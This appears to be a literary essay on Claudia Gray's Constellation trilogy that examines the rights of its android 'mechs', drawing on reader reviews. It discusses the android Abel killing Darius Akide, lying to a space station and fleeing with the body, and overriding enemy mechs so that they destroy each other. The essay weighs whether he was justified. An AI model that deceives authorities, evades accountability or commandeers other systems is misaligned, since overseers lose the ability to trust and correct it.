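According to a Goodreads reviewer, Noemi is angry when she wakes because she is afraid, and she tells Abel that she isn't angry at him. He accepts that she has to adjust emotionally as well as physically. Another reviewer had expected a furious row and was pleased that Noemi understood Abel. Her forgiveness is believable, but neither forgiveness nor anger could show whether Abel had the right to decide for her that she should live.

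Gray spends little time on the question, though Esther's objection deserved more. Noemi has new abilities. She also has a lot of troubles, Forever Young Adult's reviewer notes, until an update completes her adaptation to the mech parts.

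## What rights do the books give to mechs?

The one law about mechs in the trilogy's opening chapters gives them no rights. It only limits how much intelligence engineers on Earth may give them.

In the Nautilus chapters, Noemi remembers this law but not its purpose. Lawmakers may have been afraid of intelligent machines, or of creating someone they would then have to treat decently. Mansfield either evaded the law or built Abel before it existed. Noemi can see that Abel is far more advanced than the mechs she has studied, although he is at least thirty years old.

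### The ordinary mechs

Mansfield's production models fight, treat patients and do manual labour, and a Goodreads reviewer adds that some are nannies. Some presumably also do sex work, since Abel has the skills of the whole line, including sexual ones. In an exchange quoted by readers on Goodreads, he suggests prostitution as the quickest way to pay for the journey. He assumes he would do it himself, because he serves Noemi, his commander. She says she can't let him sell his body, and he replies that it would be "closer to a rental".

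The exchange is a joke, and readers enjoyed it. But a person who sells sex can refuse a customer, while Abel makes the offer because of his rank. A mech used only for sex work would have nobody like Noemi to object on its behalf.

The mechs' designer made all of them able to endure human anger, both emotional and physical, presumably because he expected owners to hit them. Abel is pleased when Noemi lets him use her first name, because no human has ever allowed him to do that. When he thinks they are about to fly to Genesis, he wonders whether her people will take him apart, put him back into space or make him serve in their armies. He decides not to ask because he has no say in it.

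Someone could defend all this by saying that ordinary mechs don't mind. Mansfield gave a digging mech only enough intelligence to dig, so there is nothing it would rather be doing. If it really feels nothing, he wrongs it no more than he would wrong a shovel, even though he chose to make it simple. His case differs from that of a factory owner who drugs children so that they never want to leave. The children's contentment would make their treatment worse, but they would be losing minds they already had.

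Noemi is slightly uncomfortable about destroying mechs even before she meets Abel. In the BingeBooks sample, she is sure that the fighters she shoots aren't alive, but they look human, and her bloodlust still feels somewhat wrong to her despite her anger. She worries about how the killing affects her rather than the mechs. Kant, who didn't think that animals had rights, objected to cruelty to them for much the same reason. Noemi also thinks of the mechs as "pure evil", which they can't be if they have no choice in what they do.

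### Whose faces the mechs have

Xu and Cruz noticed that Mansfield's disposable mechs often look like women or people of colour. Cruz let the first one or two mentions pass, then saw a pattern that made her uncomfortable. She thought Gray had done it deliberately. Xu suggested that Mansfield was acting on his own prejudices, since he created all the mechs. Cruz agreed, adding that people can reveal their biases without being aware of them.

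The early chapters fit this reading. Earth sends Charlie mechs into battle by the dozen, and they have deep tan skin and black hair. Abel, the one mech Mansfield meant to keep, has gold hair and blue eyes, and the Kirkus review of the first book describes Mansfield as white. So Mansfield sold mechs with other people's faces and kept his own for the body he hoped to live in. Noemi, who is of Latin American and Polynesian descent, has to learn to fire at someone who looks like her brother.

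Some of the pattern may be Gray's rather than Mansfield's, however. Kirkus Reviews' reviewer warned that readers of the second book might raise their eyebrows at a character Mansfield didn't design, one of the two named leaders of an extremist group, who seemed to be Arab.

Xu liked a scene in which Abel buys a bowl of ramen while checking flight schedules. Abel deliberately fumbles with his chopsticks now and then, and the human staff suspect nothing. Xu thought he was imitating what people expect of a white man. A Charlie could not pass as human this way, because people would recognise its face. Part of Abel's freedom in the first book comes from not being recognised.

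### The choice at the Gate

At first, Noemi is willing to let Abel die. She would gladly give her own life to close the Gate, so she reasons that she can ask a mech to give up "whatever it is he has". By the end of the first book, she understands much better what he has and refuses to let him die.

Abel himself says he does not count as an innocent because mechs are disposable "by purpose and design", in a passage that Goodreads reviewer Simona B. quotes from the advance copy.

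This is a bad argument. It shows what manufacturers want from mechs, but innocence depends on what someone has done. The Elder Council also has a purpose for Noemi's generation. Its supporters give speeches asking people to sacrifice their lives and their children, and most of the soldiers around Noemi are between sixteen and twenty-eight. Nobody would say that a seventeen-year-old pilot isn't innocent because her commanders have trained her to die. Abel also says that mechs risk their *lives*, which is inconsistent with treating them as disposable.

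Noemi answers that a victory won by sacrificing an innocent is no victory, and adds, "It's the end of us." Presumably she means that Genesis claims to be fighting because life is sacred, and would have nothing left to fight for if it won this way.

Genesis has a serious case against Noemi for sparing Abel. Thousands of its people had already died, and whole towns were rubble. The Masada Run would kill seventy-five pilots and gain a few years at best, whereas Abel could have closed the Gate for good. Noemi also accepts such trade-offs in ordinary combat. When a mech seizes a pilot's ship, she would normally fire on both, because the pilot is as good as dead and she can at least destroy the mech. A parent on Genesis might well ask why she would sacrifice a comrade but not a machine from Earth.

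She could reply that the captured pilot will die whatever she does, while Abel might live another two hundred years. That difference is real, but it would not comfort the parents of the next pilot who dies.

The plague in the second book also came through the Gate Noemi had left standing. Her commanders share the blame, because according to Kirkus Reviews she wanted to destroy the probes at once and got into trouble for it. By the time the order came, it was too late to stop them all. Without a Gate there would have been no probes, but closing it would have shut out the billions of people on Earth who needed somewhere to live. It would also have made the peace at the end of the trilogy, in which Genesis takes in settlers, very hard to reach, though Noemi couldn't have known that.

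Abel volunteers, which is a more awkward problem for Noemi. In a speech that seems to belong to this scene, he tells her that he has made friends, broken free from Mansfield and learned what it means to love someone. Now that he has lived, he says, he can be ready to die for her and for something he believes in. If he is a person, he has as much right to give his life as she had when she signed up for the Masada Run. By refusing, she treats him as precious, but not quite as someone who can make this decision for himself.

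The better of two defences of Noemi is that she had no obligation to accept the mech's offer, and she would have been the one using him. The other is that a mech whose maker taught him that he was disposable perhaps can't volunteer freely. But as Simona B. points out, Noemi has also spent most of her life believing that she was unimportant and expendable, and Genesis accepted her as a volunteer without hesitation.

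### The death of Darius Akide

At the end of the second book, Akide tries to sacrifice Abel, which Noemi had refused to do. Akide is a former student of Mansfield's, so he is not ignorant. He also has less need to sacrifice Abel than Noemi had, because Genesis is winning the battle. He tries to kill Abel and shoots Noemi, and Abel kills him.

Abel doesn't expect Genesis to accept that "a machine has a right to self-defense". At the start of the third book, he lies to the space station that hails him and flees with Akide's body still on board. Later the council wants to try him for murder. According to a Goodreads reviewer, Noemi argues that the council can't put Abel on trial if he is just a machine with no basic rights, and that if it treats him as a human, he killed Akide to defend himself and her. The argument evidently works, because she and Abel leave together to explore.

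The argument was risky because something that can't commit murder has no right to a trial either. When a dog kills someone, the authorities put it down without charging it. Virginia saw the danger on the day Akide died. She told Abel that no jury would convict a human for what he had done. When he said a jury would judge him differently, she agreed: "They'd shut you down fast."

The council had already ruled that Abel was a soulless automaton, so it could have dismantled him without a trial, and Noemi's point about machines would have given it no reason to stop. It might also have asked who was responsible for the machine, which could have implicated Noemi, his former commander. She was fortunate that the council wanted a trial, because that meant it was already treating Abel as someone who could answer for his actions.

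Abel's safety therefore depends on the claim of self-defence, which his own account of the killing does little to support. His programming should let him kill only to save a human life, and he thinks killing Akide didn't meet that condition, because Akide had already shot Noemi. He considers it murder. He tells Virginia that he hasn't found the error that allowed it, and that only a rare combination of traumas could have affected him so badly.

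Virginia argues that Akide had just tried to kill Abel and then shot someone he loved in front of him, and that most humans would have killed Akide or tried to. She doesn't say that Abel was defending anyone. A lawyer might call Akide's actions provocation, which in many legal systems reduces murder to manslaughter but doesn't excuse the killing. The reviewer for Forever Young Adult writes that Abel killed Akide "for shooting Noemi", which sounds more like retaliation than defence.

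Noemi's view is still defensible, and Abel may be judging himself too harshly. She was badly wounded but alive, and Akide, who had come to destroy Abel, was presumably still armed. He could have fired again at either of them, and a human in Abel's place would not have had to wait for him to do so.

It also matters whether there was an error. If Abel's programming was working, something in him judged that Noemi's life was still at stake, and he defended her as Mansfield had designed him to. This explanation best clears him, but it also makes him look most like a machine. If grief and anger drove him past his programming, he acted much more like a person but has a weaker claim to have been defending anyone.

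Under Noemi's argument, Abel avoids punishment either way, so the council doesn't have to decide what he is. He goes free without a ruling that other mechs could rely on. The Goodreads reviewer says the council then offers Noemi her citizenship back, but mentions no such offer to Abel.

### The mechs Abel turned on one another

Before he killed Akide, Abel had caused the destruction of a great many mechs, and nobody wants to try him for their destruction. In the Battle of Genesis, he turned Earth's fighters against each other, and after that his allies hardly needed to fire.

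The third book opens with demolished mechs drifting among the ships, some with splintered metal sticking out of their limbs and others indistinguishable from human corpses. Abel looks at the wreckage with some satisfaction, because Noemi has taught him to recognise Earth's tyranny. He is reluctant to tell Virginia what he did, but only because it gave him a headache and a nosebleed. The nosebleed alarms her, and neither of them mentions the mechs.

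Abel had good reasons to order the mechs to attack each other. They were killing people he wanted to protect, and the pilots of Genesis would have kept shooting at them anyway. But if he could give them that order, he could perhaps have ordered them to stop instead. Virginia first describes what happened as shutting them down, and Abel has to correct her. Noemi knows that a carrier ship can send its mechs an override, so Earth might have been able to make idle mechs fight again, but Abel says only that what he did was necessary.

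Abel knows what it is like to receive this kind of order, but he managed to disobey Mansfield's, while the Charlies and Queens could not disobey his.

How much it matters that mechs are destroyed depends on whether they had anything to lose. In the second book, Abel says that mechs can't care. He should know, since he has the skills of every model, but the claim is already false of Abel himself. He wasn't supposed to hope either, until thirty years alone changed him. Charlies don't get that long, because they are sent out of a ship's hold and shot. A Charlie might spend thirty years in an equipment bay and come out unchanged, because Mansfield gave it a less capable mind, but nobody seems to have tested this.

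### One mech or all of them?

According to the publisher's description of the third book, Noemi will try to create a world in which anyone, "even a mech", can be free. Abel certainly ends up free, but he is the only character identified as a mech in the Goodreads review that describes the last chapter in most detail. The reviewer says that Virginia is a hero on her planet, two other friends are helping Haven, and Harriet and Zayan, a pair of Vagabonds, are settling happily on Genesis, where a crowd cheers the decision to admit newcomers. The reviewer also says that Abel frees "the mother" before Gillian surrenders, but not who she is or whether she is a mech.

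None of the reviewers on that page mentions anyone freeing the ordinary mechs. They may have left it out, but a reviewer who noted where Harriet and Zayan had moved would probably have noted a general emancipation too. Another reviewer quotes Abel citing a Russian proverb, "Never celebrate the death of the czar", which Noemi takes as a warning to find out first what might replace him. Likewise, when Earth loses control of the colonies, the mechs there may simply get a new commander.

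Readers who argue for Abel's rights usually start from what makes him unusual. One Goodreads reviewer insists that a mech with a soul deserves rights. On The StoryGraph, dani_bugz counts Abel as human because his thoughts, feelings and behaviour are unique to him, while the other mechs lack emotions and individuality. Still, dani_bugz considers a being that can't feel or reason from its own experience a grey area rather than a mere thing. A Charlie would also struggle to qualify as an individual, because Mansfield gave every Charlie the same face and job.

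The events of the trilogy fit the first reading, in which Abel earns rights by being exceptional, better than the alternative, in which the books condemn mech servitude as such. Gray's portrayal of the people who make and use mechs, including Mansfield's prejudices and his customers' tempers, gives the alternative some support. But it could show that the masters are bad without showing that they harm the mechs. When Noemi calls Earth cowardly for fighting with robots, she is complaining on behalf of humans. And if Gray wanted readers to see the fighters as slaves, it is strange that her hero makes them destroy each other and worries only about his headache.

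That puts any future mech who is a person in danger. The mech would have to show that it was a person before anyone had a reason not to destroy it, and Noemi had Abel in an air lock when she was still certain that he was a thing. Such mistakes will become more likely if anyone keeps developing Gillian's organic mechs and giving them brains fit for a human mind. Gillian surrenders at the end, but the reviewers don't mention what happens to her designs.
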